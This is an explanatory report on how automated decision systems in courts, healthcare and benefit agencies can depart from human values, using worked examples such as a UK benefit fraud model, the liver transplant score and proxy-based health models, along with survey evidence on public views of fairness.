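# When automated decisions in criminal justice, healthcare and social services conflict with human values

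## How automated decisions are made in courts, clinics and benefit offices

An automated decision system is software that makes, recommends or ranks decisions about people. Judges consult it when deciding whom to release before trial. Hospitals and health insurers use it to rank patients or approve their care, and benefit agencies use it to determine who qualifies for money and which claims to check further. The software may apply written rules, compute a statistical score, or run a large language model, which is an AI model trained on text to produce text. Some of these systems are decades old. In 1988, Britain's Commission for Racial Equality ruled that a medical school had discriminated because its program for choosing interviewees worked against women and people whose names did not look European. The case appears in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Review into bias in algorithmic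 decision-making* (2020), which the UK government commissioned.

Governments have struggled to define automated decision-making. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) describes a New York City task force whose members spent their first months unable to agree on a definition, or on whether an Excel spreadsheet could meet it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* offers a workable test, under which software counts if it assists or replaces human judgment at any point in a decision that can affect someone's rights or interests. This includes a program that summarises a client's file for an officer, even though the officer decides, but not one that turns away applicants under 18 because the regulation sets that age. The breadth is sensible because software can determine which files an officer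 opens even when an agency truthfully reports that a person makes every refusal.

### Misaligned or merely wrong

Value misalignment is a lasting gap between the norms a decision should follow and what the system's design and use reward. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) defines norms as shared rules or expectations that guide behaviour, and many of them are law.

An accurate system can still be misaligned with human values. Santa Clara County in California has a tool that predicts which homeless people will cost public services the most over the next year, so that the county can house them first. Levy and colleagues point out that even if its predictions were perfect, a young person who costs little now but faces decades of suffering would rank low. They add that women or immigrants might also rank low if they cost less for reasons unrelated to their need. The tool uses cost as a proxy, a measurable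 quantity used in place of the thing that matters.

New York City's MyCity chatbot, built on a language model to advise business owners, gave an answer that was simply inaccurate. It told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. Nobody disputed what the chatbot should have answered, and better testing could have fixed the error. More accurate cost predictions, by contrast, would not help the young person in Santa Clara.

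Real cases often mix the two, so *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) covers both the framing of the problem and the quality of the data. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) separates three sources of misalignment. The formal objective may miss the real goal, the people in charge may be unable to see or verify what the system does, or the system may serve some stakeholders at the expense of others. Predictive policing can suffer from all three. Police want less crime, but the model learns from arrests, which partly reflect where police already patrol, and the residents of those streets have the least power to correct the model.

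### Four types of system

The simplest automated systems to describe apply fixed rules written by programmers, as the benefit-eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California do. According to *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026), these platforms typically failed because programmers had coded the rules wrongly. A correctly coded rule can also do harm. The paper's example is a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment, which may deny them to women on maternity leave.

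A points-based score adds up points for a short list of facts about a person. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many US courts use before trial, has nine factors, including age at arrest, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed court dates. Each factor earns points based on how strongly it is associated with the outcome, according to the Laura & John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). The PSA produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a flag for the risk of violence. The sums are simple enough to do by hand, and race, ethnicity and geography play no part, according to Utah Courts' *PSA FAQs*. Scores like these are called risk scores, which are numbers or categories that express how likely a person is to have a given outcome.

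To build a machine-learned model, developers supply past cases and a target variable, the recorded outcome they want the model to predict, and a training procedure finds the weights. An auditor can read the weights of some models, such as the form of regression that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Even experts cannot understand other models, such as deep neural networks, by reading the weights, so they have to test them by varying the inputs and watching the outputs.

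Large language models are also machine-learned, but an outside company has usually trained them on general text before any agency adapts them to a task. The agency often cannot inspect that training. The model will also write a fluent explanation on request, which can mislead the agency because it need not reflect what produced the answer. Rystrøm and colleagues use a slightly different division of five classes, which splits machine-learned models by legibility and gives a separate class to agents, which carry out a series of actions by themselves.

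### Where the software enters

An automated system's power depends on whether it selects cases, advises an official or decides alone, not on its type.

| Sector | Selecting cases | Advising an official | Deciding alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | Predictive policing: machine-learned | PSA before trial: points-based | An officer or judge keeps the last step in both |
| Healthcare | Order of staff for Covid-19 vaccines at Stanford: fixed rules | Models for medical images: machine-learned | Prescription renewals in Utah: AI chatbot |
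| Social services | Fraud checks on UK benefit advances: machine-learned | Allegheny family score: machine-learned | State eligibility platforms: fixed rules, often with staff checking samples |

Stanford's rules put senior administrators ahead of frontline workers. Staff blamed a "very complex algorithm", but as Levy and colleagues observe, it had applied the rules as people had written them. Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, reports that Utah is the first US state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, and that the board wants the pilot halted. State officials waived the requirements that would have blocked the pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

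The use of automated decisions in social services is still unsettled. South Africa's High Court held the automated vetting of a relief grant unconstitutional, and the government has appealed, as Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains. In November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a model to pick existing claims for review, with staff making the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

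### One claim, from data to letter

Ruth, an invented claimant, asks for an advance on her first payment of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. Her request follows the route described in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of a fraud model for the benefit. The settings are invented because DWP withholds the model's architecture and most details of its data.

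Ruth's form holds her age, address, rent and household. The agency's analysts chose which of these the model uses. They also chose its target variable. No file records who really committed fraud, so they substituted past requests that staff had refused. Using refusals in place of fraud is a policy choice, even if nobody at the agency discussed it as one.

The model gives Ruth a score of 0.71. The training procedure, not a person, set the weights behind that score by fitting them to the past cases. But managers chose the threshold, the score above which staff check a request, and they set it at 0.65 because staff can check about 250 requests in every 1,000. Someone who scores 0.64 gets the money automatically.

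Ruth's request goes to an official for human review, in which a person checks an automated output before or after it takes effect. The information shown to the official is another design choice. DWP does not show its staff a risk rating or tell them that a model made the referral, and it mixes in some randomly chosen requests. These are sensible precautions against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The official asks Ruth for proof of her tenancy by a deadline that managers set. The proof arrives late, and the official refuses her request.

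The agency then sends Ruth a letter. The law sets its minimum contents, and a digital team wrote the template. The letter can be faulty even when the earlier steps were sound. *You reap what you code* (2023), by the charity Child Poverty Action Group, found Universal Credit notices that gave inadequate reasons and described appeal rights inaccurately. In Ruth's letter, the agency says it could not verify her circumstances. She may appeal, but her appeal will probably be about a tenancy agreement and may never address the choice of fields, target and threshold. Meanwhile, the agency records the refusal of her claim as a correct referral and may use that record to train the next version of the model.

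### A thousand claimants

Whether the model works well depends on its results for everyone who applies. Suppose 1,000 people ask for advances and we know which requests are fraudulent, though the agency does not.

| | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four figures follow.

- The base rate, how common the outcome is in the group, is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.
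- The false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags, is 180 out of 900, or 20%.
- The false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom it fails to flag, is 30 out of 100, or 30%.
- The predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the outcome, is 70 out of 250, or 28%.

The second figure is easy to confuse with the fourth. In this example, 72% of the people flagged are innocent, including Ruth, but a false positive rate of 20% can be misread as meaning that only 20% are. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because a system that flagged nobody would classify 900 of the 1,000 people correctly, compared with the model's 790, but would catch no fraud.

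Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If managers raised it so that the model flagged only 40 fraudulent and 45 genuine requests, the false positive rate would fall to 5% and the predictive value would rise to 47%, but the agency would miss 60 of the 100 frauds. Managers can't calculate the right setting without judging how bad each error is. At DWP, a flag delays a genuine request by a median of one day, while the same kind of error in a bail court can put someone in jail.

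DWP describes its model as about three times more effective at finding fraud risk than random selection. The invented model does about as well, at 28% against 10%. Yet the ratio alone leaves the predictive value open: with a base rate of 1%, a model three times better than chance would be wrong about 97 of every 100 people it flagged. The money at stake can also be modest. Over three years staff rejected around 7,000 requests that the real model had flagged, which saved less than £5 million, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

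The cells of such a table are hard to fill with real data. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, counts a referral as correct when an official then refuses payment, even if the refusal was a mistake. The "not flagged" row is harder still, because agencies seldom learn whether a request they paid without checking was fraudulent. Checking some requests at random helps, but courts have no such remedy for the people they detain, since nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have missed a court date.

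Scores can also be calibrated, meaning that people with the same score have the outcome at the same observed rate in every group. Fresno County, California, for instance, associates a score of 2 on the PSA's scale for new arrests with an 85% success rate. If the scale is calibrated by sex, about 85 in 100 women and 85 in 100 men with that score will avoid a new arrest. Calibration does not guarantee equal false positive rates, and the two aims generally conflict when base rates differ between groups.

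### The norms at stake

Equal treatment has the firmest legal basis. Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbids treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability. It also forbids policies that apply to everyone but put a protected group at a disadvantage without a legitimate reason. A model that uses postcodes may breach the second rule, because postcode and race are correlated. That depends on proportionality, the requirement that a measure be a fitting means to a legitimate aim. Proportionality also applies well beyond discrimination law. APPR, an organisation that promotes the PSA, notes that the US Supreme Court treats liberty before trial as the norm and detention as a limited exception.

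Need matters in benefits and healthcare because legislators create benefits for people who lack something and clinicians owe care to people who are ill. Desert, or what a person deserves, matters mainly in criminal law, where punishment is supposed to depend on what the person has done. A prediction of rearrest estimates what a person may do from what similar people did. A court that lengthens a sentence because of that prediction is no longer basing the whole sentence on desert, even if the prediction comes true.

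Individual consideration is the claim to have one's own circumstances weighed. This was at issue in 2020, when UK governments cancelled school exams and adjusted the grades teachers had assigned to resemble the distribution of earlier years. The overall distribution can be right even when a particular pupil's grade has little to do with her work. The claims to reasons and a hearing come from administrative law, which in most democracies requires officials to explain consequential decisions to the people affected and let them respond.

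Human officials also break all of these norms, through prejudice, fatigue or haste. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found the evidence unclear on whether algorithmic tools carry more or less risk of bias than the human processes that preceded them. A fair assessment of any system therefore compares it with how the office worked without the software.

### Kinds of evidence

Surveys record what people want from these decisions, though usually in cases where the respondent has nothing at stake. Theory can prove that two aims conflict under stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. Statistical audits cover real decisions in bulk, but any errors in the recorded outcomes carry over into the results, as with Ruth's refusal. Experiments can isolate a cause by changing one detail of a case, but the files are invented and the participants have little at stake. Official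 inquiries often obtain internal documents that no researcher would see, but governments tend to order them after a disaster, so they are a poor guide to how common disasters are. Court records contain both sworn evidence and unproven allegations, and if a case settles, nobody may ever learn which allegations were true.

Findings about one type of system also transfer poorly to another. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed much-cited research on AI in public administration and found that 31% of the papers used one kind of system to motivate the work but studied another, and 41% drew conclusions broader than the system they studied could support.

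## Surveys: what people want these decisions to respect

The law leaves many questions about these decisions open, such as whether a bail score may be based partly on the arrests of a defendant's friends, or how many wrongful refusals of benefits are acceptable in exchange for faster decisions. Anyone who calls a system misaligned has to say which norm it violates, and surveys and interviews are the most direct evidence of the norms people hold.

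### Benefits, cancer scans and facial recognition

*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, gives a detailed picture of British opinion. In October and November 2024, the institutes asked 3,513 UK residents from a randomly recruited panel about eight uses of AI. Respondents separately rated how beneficial and how concerning they found each use, then selected specific hopes and worries from a list.

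| Use of AI | See it as beneficial | Worry that staff will rely on it too much | Worry that nobody will know who is responsible for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing cancer risk from a scan | 86% | 64% | 50% |
| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | 57% | 45% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare | 47% | 60% | 52% |

These two worries are about as common for welfare as for the other uses, but people expect far less benefit from the welfare tool. More of them are also concerned about it overall (59%, against 39% for facial recognition). One likely reason is that 60% worried the software would be less able than welfare officers to take account of a person's circumstances. Only 14% thought it would discriminate more than officers do, while 39% thought it would discriminate less.

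Most respondents also wanted automated decisions to be explained. The institutes told them that AI systems aim to decide faster and more accurately than people can, but that it may not always be possible to explain how the systems reached a decision. Even so, 62% said decisions should always come with an explanation, and only 8% put accuracy first.

Opinion differs by group. Among Black respondents, 57% were concerned about police facial recognition and 71% about welfare assessments. Among Asian respondents, 52% were concerned about police facial recognition. Only 198 Black people took part, so their figures could be off by about seven points either way, but the gap on facial recognition is much larger than that. People on low incomes, who are more likely to need welfare, saw less net benefit in most uses, even after the analysts controlled for age, education, ethnicity and other factors.

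Only 18% of respondents had heard of AI assessing welfare claims, so most were judging something new to them. Concern about this use had risen from 44% two years earlier, but the institutes caution that the two surveys had different respondents and that the earlier one did not cover Northern Ireland.

### Which facts a bail score may use

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked Americans about COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some US courts use. The COMPAS questionnaire covers much more than crime, including school grades and whether the defendant often feels left out. The researchers described ten kinds of input and asked whether each was fair to use in bail decisions. The shares below come from 196 experienced workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

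| Input | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Defendant's own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and home | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

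A second sample of 380 people, chosen to resemble the US population, ranked the inputs in a similar order but agreed with one another less.

When the researchers asked for reasons in a pilot survey, 74% of answers mentioned relevance, and far fewer mentioned anything to do with discrimination. They then asked respondents to rate each input on eight properties, such as whether it is relevant, whether a person can choose it and whether it can cause someone to breach bail. A single statistical model used these ratings to predict whether a person would call an input fair, with about 88% accuracy. Because one set of weights worked for nearly everyone, the researchers concluded that people mostly share the same moral reasoning and disagree about facts, especially about cause and effect.

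This result is hopeful because evidence can settle some factual disputes. However, people who already dislike an input may be readier to call it irrelevant, so their factual ratings may follow from their moral judgments. The researchers found that asking about fairness barely changed the factual ratings on average, but both answers could still express one underlying attitude.

Specialists tend to start from a different idea of fairness. *From Awareness to Action* (Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab, 2026) surveyed 73 researchers at Dutch institutions who work on machine learning in public health. They most often defined fairness as equal treatment (29%) or the handling of protected attributes (27%). The sample is small and covers public health rather than bail. Still, a developer who checks only for gaps between groups could miss the American respondents' most common objection, that an input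 is irrelevant to the case.

To study who disagrees, a follow-up by Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020), *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, asked 329 Americans to rate the fairness of eight inputs from 1 to 7. Very conservative respondents gave ratings about one point higher than very liberal ones, but people of all political leanings ranked the inputs in nearly the same order, with charges and adult record at the top, juvenile record in the middle, and age, gender and race at the bottom. By that standard, most of the Public Safety Assessment's factors are acceptable, but its use of age at arrest is not.

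Direct experience mattered too. Respondents who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.8 points lower than others did, and the use of juvenile misdemeanours 0.7 points lower. This is the closest either bail study comes to the views of defendants, but only about 48 people had attended a hearing, and they may have gone as relatives, witnesses or lawyers rather than as defendants.

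### Waiting time against wrongful refusals

A benefit office that automates its decisions may pay people sooner but wrongly refuse more of them. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, measured how people weigh speed against wrongful refusals. They surveyed a representative sample of 987 Americans, a fifth of whom were claiming welfare, using 36 combinations of speed and error. A public servant would take eight weeks, while an AI program would be one to six weeks faster but make 5% to 30% more false rejections. Respondents marked their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). About half answered for themselves. The rest answered as they thought the other group would, with claimants answering as non-claimants and non-claimants as claimants.

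Ratings rose with each week saved and fell with each additional false rejection. One week saved offset an increase of 2.4 percentage points in false rejections. In a UK study of 1,462 people, about half of them on Universal Credit, one week offset 5 points. The two results are closer when measured as a share of the total wait, because the UK study assumed a wait of four weeks instead of eight.

The rate describes how ratings change, not whether they ever favour the software, so it doesn't show that people would accept the program on those terms. When the program was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, the average UK rating was 45.4, slightly in favour of the human.

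Claimants were less positive about the program than non-claimants, by an average of 5.9 points on a 100-point scale in the US and 5.7 in the UK. These gaps are modest, but averaging hides them. Claimants made up only a fifth of the US sample, so the overall US average was about one point from the non-claimants' view and nearly five from the claimants'. A government that adjusted its system to match average opinion would mostly be following people who do not depend on it.

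Non-claimants also can't easily correct for this by imagining themselves in a claimant's place. They overestimated claimants' willingness to use the program by 6.4 points in the US. In the UK they overestimated it by 4.2 points, even though the researchers paid them three pence for every guess within five points of the truth. The researchers found no sign that knowing a claimant or having claimed other benefits improved the guesses. When UK claimants guessed the non-claimants' view, they were off by only 0.9 points, an error that could easily be due to chance, but US claimants were off by 4.8.

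A third study suggests that a greater fear of wrongful refusals does not explain claimants' views. Dong and colleagues asked 800 Americans, half of them claimants, to choose between pairs of AI programs, with no human option. Compared with non-claimants, claimants gave about 9% less weight to false rejections and about half as much weight to speed. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may have other priorities that non-claimants fail to see and that a survey about speed and error cannot reveal. Claimants' advantage in guessing the other group's preferences also shrank, because they misjudged how much non-claimants cared about accuracy.

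### Patients, families and caseworkers

The Dutch public is wary of automated decision-making in healthcare. Westerbeek, de León and van Weert (2026), in *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare*, analysed answers from 3,915 members of a panel that represents the Dutch population. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement averaged 4.82 that more automated decision-making in healthcare will be risky, 3.51 that it will be helpful, and 3.10 that it will make care fairer. Respondents who trusted physicians to tell AI-generated content from human content were somewhat more likely to expect fairness. The researchers take this as a sign that people value human oversight. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because recognising AI-generated content is a different skill from catching a bad recommendation.

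These are the views of the general public, but sick people have more at stake. In January 2026 the US health policy organisation KFF polled 1,426 adults. Among those with insurance, 47% said their insurer had denied, delayed or altered their care in the past two years, as did 57% of those with chronic conditions. About a third of those affected reported major harm to their mental health, and a quarter reported major harm to their physical health. The figures cover all insurers' decisions, whether or not software was involved, so they don't measure attitudes to AI. But they show that a poll of all adults gives too little weight to the people who face these decisions most often.

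Interviews and workshops reach fewer people than surveys, but they let participants reject all the options, which a survey offering only a choice between two programs does not. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, 2022) reports on seven workshops with 35 people who had been through the US child welfare system or worked in it. Earlier researchers had mostly asked such people what worried them about predictive models, and less often whether agencies should use the models at all. Participants feared that the models would perpetuate or worsen the system's existing problems, and some of the alternatives they proposed used little or no technology.

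Caseworkers also care about circumstances that a score leaves out. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) describes earlier research on the Allegheny tool, in which call screeners relied more on their understanding of a family's situation than on the predicted risk. In *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the public sector, one British interviewee opposed any use of AI for decisions about benefit payments or claims. Another described a social worker who had Microsoft's Copilot summarise an assessment and found "something completely different" in the summary. If she had not read it, the client might have received the wrong care plan.

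### How much weight opinion can bear

Survey answers depend heavily on the question. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports a poll of more than 2,000 UK adults in which 41% agreed that AI is dangerous and should not be used in the public sector. Yet large majorities in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey saw benefits in using AI for cancer scans and police facial recognition. People evidently judge "AI" differently from a named tool. The poll's statement also combines two claims that respondents might want to answer separately.

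The first two studies by Dong and colleagues used the measure "5% more false rejections", which is ambiguous. If officials wrongly refuse 300 out of 1,000 eligible people, a program that makes 5% more errors could wrongly refuse 315 people, if the 5% is of the 300 errors, or 350, if it is of all 1,000 people. The third study avoided the problem by stating the resulting rate.

Researchers have summarized a 2020 Dutch survey by Theo Araujo and colleagues in seemingly opposite ways. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues say it found that people preferred algorithmic decisions in high-stakes health and justice cases. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, by Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), cites it among studies in which the public considers AI in the legal system especially risky and gives it low approval. Both summaries could be correct, since someone can think a tool is risky and still prefer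 it to the official who would otherwise decide.

Offering people what they say they want may also not change their choices. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 65% said that a procedure for appealing against AI decisions would make them more comfortable. But when Dong and colleagues told some UK participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant, participants believed it and their preferences did not measurably change. Evidence on transparency is also mixed. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a research review, describes one experiment in which transparency made an algorithm seem fairer and another in which it made no significant difference.

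Better survey questions would not solve the deeper problem that a majority can approve of an unjust practice. Nearly everyone could gain a little if police find wanted people faster, but a false match harms only the person they stop. People who expect never to be stopped by mistake can sincerely call the system beneficial. Discrimination law exists partly for such cases, and Britain's Equality Act contains no exception for popular policies.

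Objections from the people affected do not settle the matter either. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite an experiment in which online workers judged an algorithm less fair when it decided against them, and a claimant whom an agency rightly refuses has as much motive to complain as one it wrongly refuses. Claimants' answers still deserve extra weight, because claimants know what it is like to depend on these decisions, and the paid guesses suggest that other people cannot reliably work it out.

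## Theory: how a measurable goal departs from the intended one

Even if everyone agreed on what a hospital or benefit office owes people, developers would still have to give a computer a recorded quantity as its target, rather than "need" or "public safety" itself. That quantity can depart from the intended goal in several ways, most of which require no bad faith.

### A proxy takes the place of the aim

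Suppose a US hospital wants to offer home visits by nurses to its sickest patients. It has no direct measure of illness, so its developers use billing records to train a model that predicts how much each patient's care will cost next year. The hospital then invites everyone whose predicted cost is above $8,000.

In a hypothetical example, Anna and Maria have the same heart disease and diabetes at the same stage. Anna lives near the clinic and goes whenever she should. Maria loses pay when she takes time off, so she skips appointments. The model's formula is $1,000 plus 80% of the patient's spending last year.

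| | Anna | Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the care she needed last year | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Cost of the care she received | $12,000 | $7,000 |
| Predicted cost next year | $10,600 | $6,600 |
| Nurse visits | Yes | No |

If Anna's and Maria's bills next year match the predictions, an auditor who compares them will conclude that the model is excellent. The fault is in the target, spending, which equals need multiplied by access to care. Maria gets only seven twelfths of the care she needs. Anna would reach the annual spending threshold of $8,750 if she needed $8,750 of care, but Maria would have to need $15,000, about 70% more. The model will underestimate the needs of any group with poor access to care, even if it has no information about who belongs to that group.

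Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, call this a mismatch between the construct (what the decision-maker cares about) and the target. They found one in every system they studied, including these three.

| System | What officials want to know | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, for bail | Risk if released before trial | Rearrest within two years, or a missed court date |
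| Allegheny family score | Child maltreatment | Foster placement or several referrals within two years |
| ImpactPro, for extra medical care | Medical need | Healthcare costs |

Arrests and referrals are imperfect proxies for what a person did, because they also depend on what police officers and neighbours do. Social scientists use imperfect proxies too, but mostly to study populations, where random errors tend to cancel out in a way they do not for a single patient.

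### The UK liver score

The proxy can be as simple as a cut-off date. Since 2018, Britain has matched most livers from brain-dead donors to patients on a national waiting list. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, expected it to increase the years of life gained from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

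When a donor liver becomes available, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each compatible patient. NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as estimated five-year survival with this liver minus estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. In effect, the score is how much more of the next five years the patient can expect to live with this liver than on the list. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

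Two invented patients show what the five-year limit does.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected life without a transplant | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| Expected life with a transplant | 35 years | 15 years |
| Same, counting only the first five years | 4.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Lifetime gain | 32.5 years | 14 years |
| Gain within five years | 2 years | 3.5 years |

The younger patient would gain more than twice as much life, but the older one gets the liver.

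The figure of 4.5 years is realistic. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85% of recipients survive five years, so expected survival within the five-year limit is about 4.5 years for most groups. This half of the score therefore differs little between patients, and the ranking mostly reflects how soon each would die without a liver. That suits the aim of preventing deaths on the list much better than the aim of gaining years of life. The developers chose five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available. A patient group had warned them in 2015 that the limit would undervalue younger patients.

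The other half of the score had a separate fault. It predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. In the first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. The developers had built separate models for the two groups from different data, so nobody could spot the problem by reading either model alone. NHS Blood and Transplant updated its estimates in October 2022. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) presented the episode as a reason for transparency.

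Those who run the scheme defend it on its results. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) simulated ranking past patients only by survival on the list, only by survival after transplant, and by the difference between the two. Ranking by the difference did best on deaths on the list and years of life. After the scheme launched, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after joining the list rose, and both changes were statistically significant. But the same reform also replaced regional offering with national offering, so a before-and-after comparison can't show how much the score contributed to these gains.

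The replies on age are weaker. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, had told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. In a statement that Narayanan and colleagues added to their essay, NHS Blood and Transplant responded that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 through other routes. These figures disprove the claim that it was impossible, but they don't show that young patients had a fair chance, which depends on how many were waiting and how ill they were. In 2023 TechInformed relayed NHS figures, first reported by the BBC, showing that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60. Even that gap is ambiguous, because any scheme that puts the most urgent patients first will make others wait.

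In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked for the scheme to cover outcomes beyond five years, for a review of how it weights age, and for quality of life on the waiting list to count. One patient, who had a transplant at 39 after waiting more than three years, described the wait as existing, not living. By late 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians were helping to evaluate and carry out any changes that a formal review required.

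### Missing outcomes and feedback loops

A bail model has to learn who commits crimes after release, but courts find this out only about the people they release. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A judge releases 40 of them because relatives came to court and promised to help, and police later rearrest four, or 10%. The files have no record of the relatives, so a model trained on these cases will give all 100 defendants a risk of 10%. If 18 of the 60 people kept in jail would also have been rearrested, the true risk for the whole group is 22%, and a court that followed the model would release people who were much riskier than it believed.

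The judge could just as well have jailed the 60 out of prejudice, even though they were no riskier than the rest. The records would look exactly the same in either case, so ten times as many records of this kind would not show which explanation is true.

Some of the best-known evidence in favour of bail algorithms rests partly on assumptions about what jailed defendants would have done if released. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, quotes a study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that used simulations to estimate a model's effects. It found that the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without increasing jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

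Treatment can also hide what would have happened without it. Researchers once built a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to develop complications. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals sent those patients to intensive care. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed intensive care, it would have withheld the treatment that kept them safe, but researchers noticed the problem in time.

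Sometimes the records come from the wrong people or places. The Allegheny score uses records of public services, so it has less information about families who pay privately for therapy. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment used 1.5 million cases from about 300 US jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that violent rearrest is less than a tenth as common in some places that use the assessment as it was in those cases, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.

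Past enforcement can also produce data that seem to justify repeating it. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but last year police happened to make 60 arrests in the north and 40 in the south. A model predicts arrests from these figures, and the police divide 100 patrols in the same proportion. If each patrol makes one arrest, next year's figures are again 60 and 40. The forecast is right every year, but the police never learn that the districts have equal crime. If they instead send 80 patrols to the district with more predicted arrests and 20 to the other, the gap widens to 80 arrests in the north and 20 in the south.

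O'Sullivan (2026) argues in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that welfare fraud models have the same weakness, because agencies have historically watched poor and minority claimants more closely. The strength of the effect depends on how an agency collects its data. Random checks, such as those Britain's benefit agency includes in its referrals, give an agency some cases that the model did not choose.

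A decision can even help cause the outcome it was meant to prevent. Wang and colleagues cite research in which higher bail made reoffending more likely. If a high score leads to high bail, the score may have helped cause some of the arrests that seem to confirm it.

### Values left out of the formula

Public officials rarely rank their goals in writing. Narayanan draws on a 1959 essay by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that administrators discover how much they value goals such as speed or accuracy only by choosing between actual policies. But somebody must state a predictive model's objective before training begins. If officials cannot, the most persistent party may get its way, or engineers may choose whichever objective is easiest to compute.

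An objective omits anything its designers did not include. A rearrest score, for example, does not account for the harm of being in jail. The legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson tried to measure that harm by asking people whether they would rather be the victim of a given crime or spend a given time in jail. They concluded that even short detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. Other survey questions might change how the harm of jail compares with the harm of crime, but any court that sets a risk threshold for detention implicitly makes that comparison, even if it surveys no one.

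Some values are also hard to measure. Many people think a patient born with liver disease has a stronger claim to a transplant than one whose drinking caused it, but no committee would want to decide how many points a drinker should lose. Years of life are easier to count. Narayanan and colleagues do not necessarily oppose maximising them, but they think the public should decide democratically whether to do so, rather than have the goal adopted for convenience.

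Turning a rule into code can remove a safeguard that nobody had written down. Suppose Ruth, the benefit claimant, sent her tenancy agreement three days late because she was in hospital. An official with discretion could accept it. If programmers code the deadline without an exception for illness, the system will refuse her, although no one decided that people in hospital should lose their money. Agencies give frontline staff discretion, even though some abuse it, because no policy can anticipate every case. The same code would stop an official from waiving the deadline only for claimants he liked.

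Operators may also understand the norm but have reasons to pursue something else. Police managers may want more speeding fines when the public wants safer roads. Some contractors that review treatments for Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, earn a share of the money their reviews save. If a model predicts what serves the operator's goal instead of the norm, making it more accurate can make matters worse.

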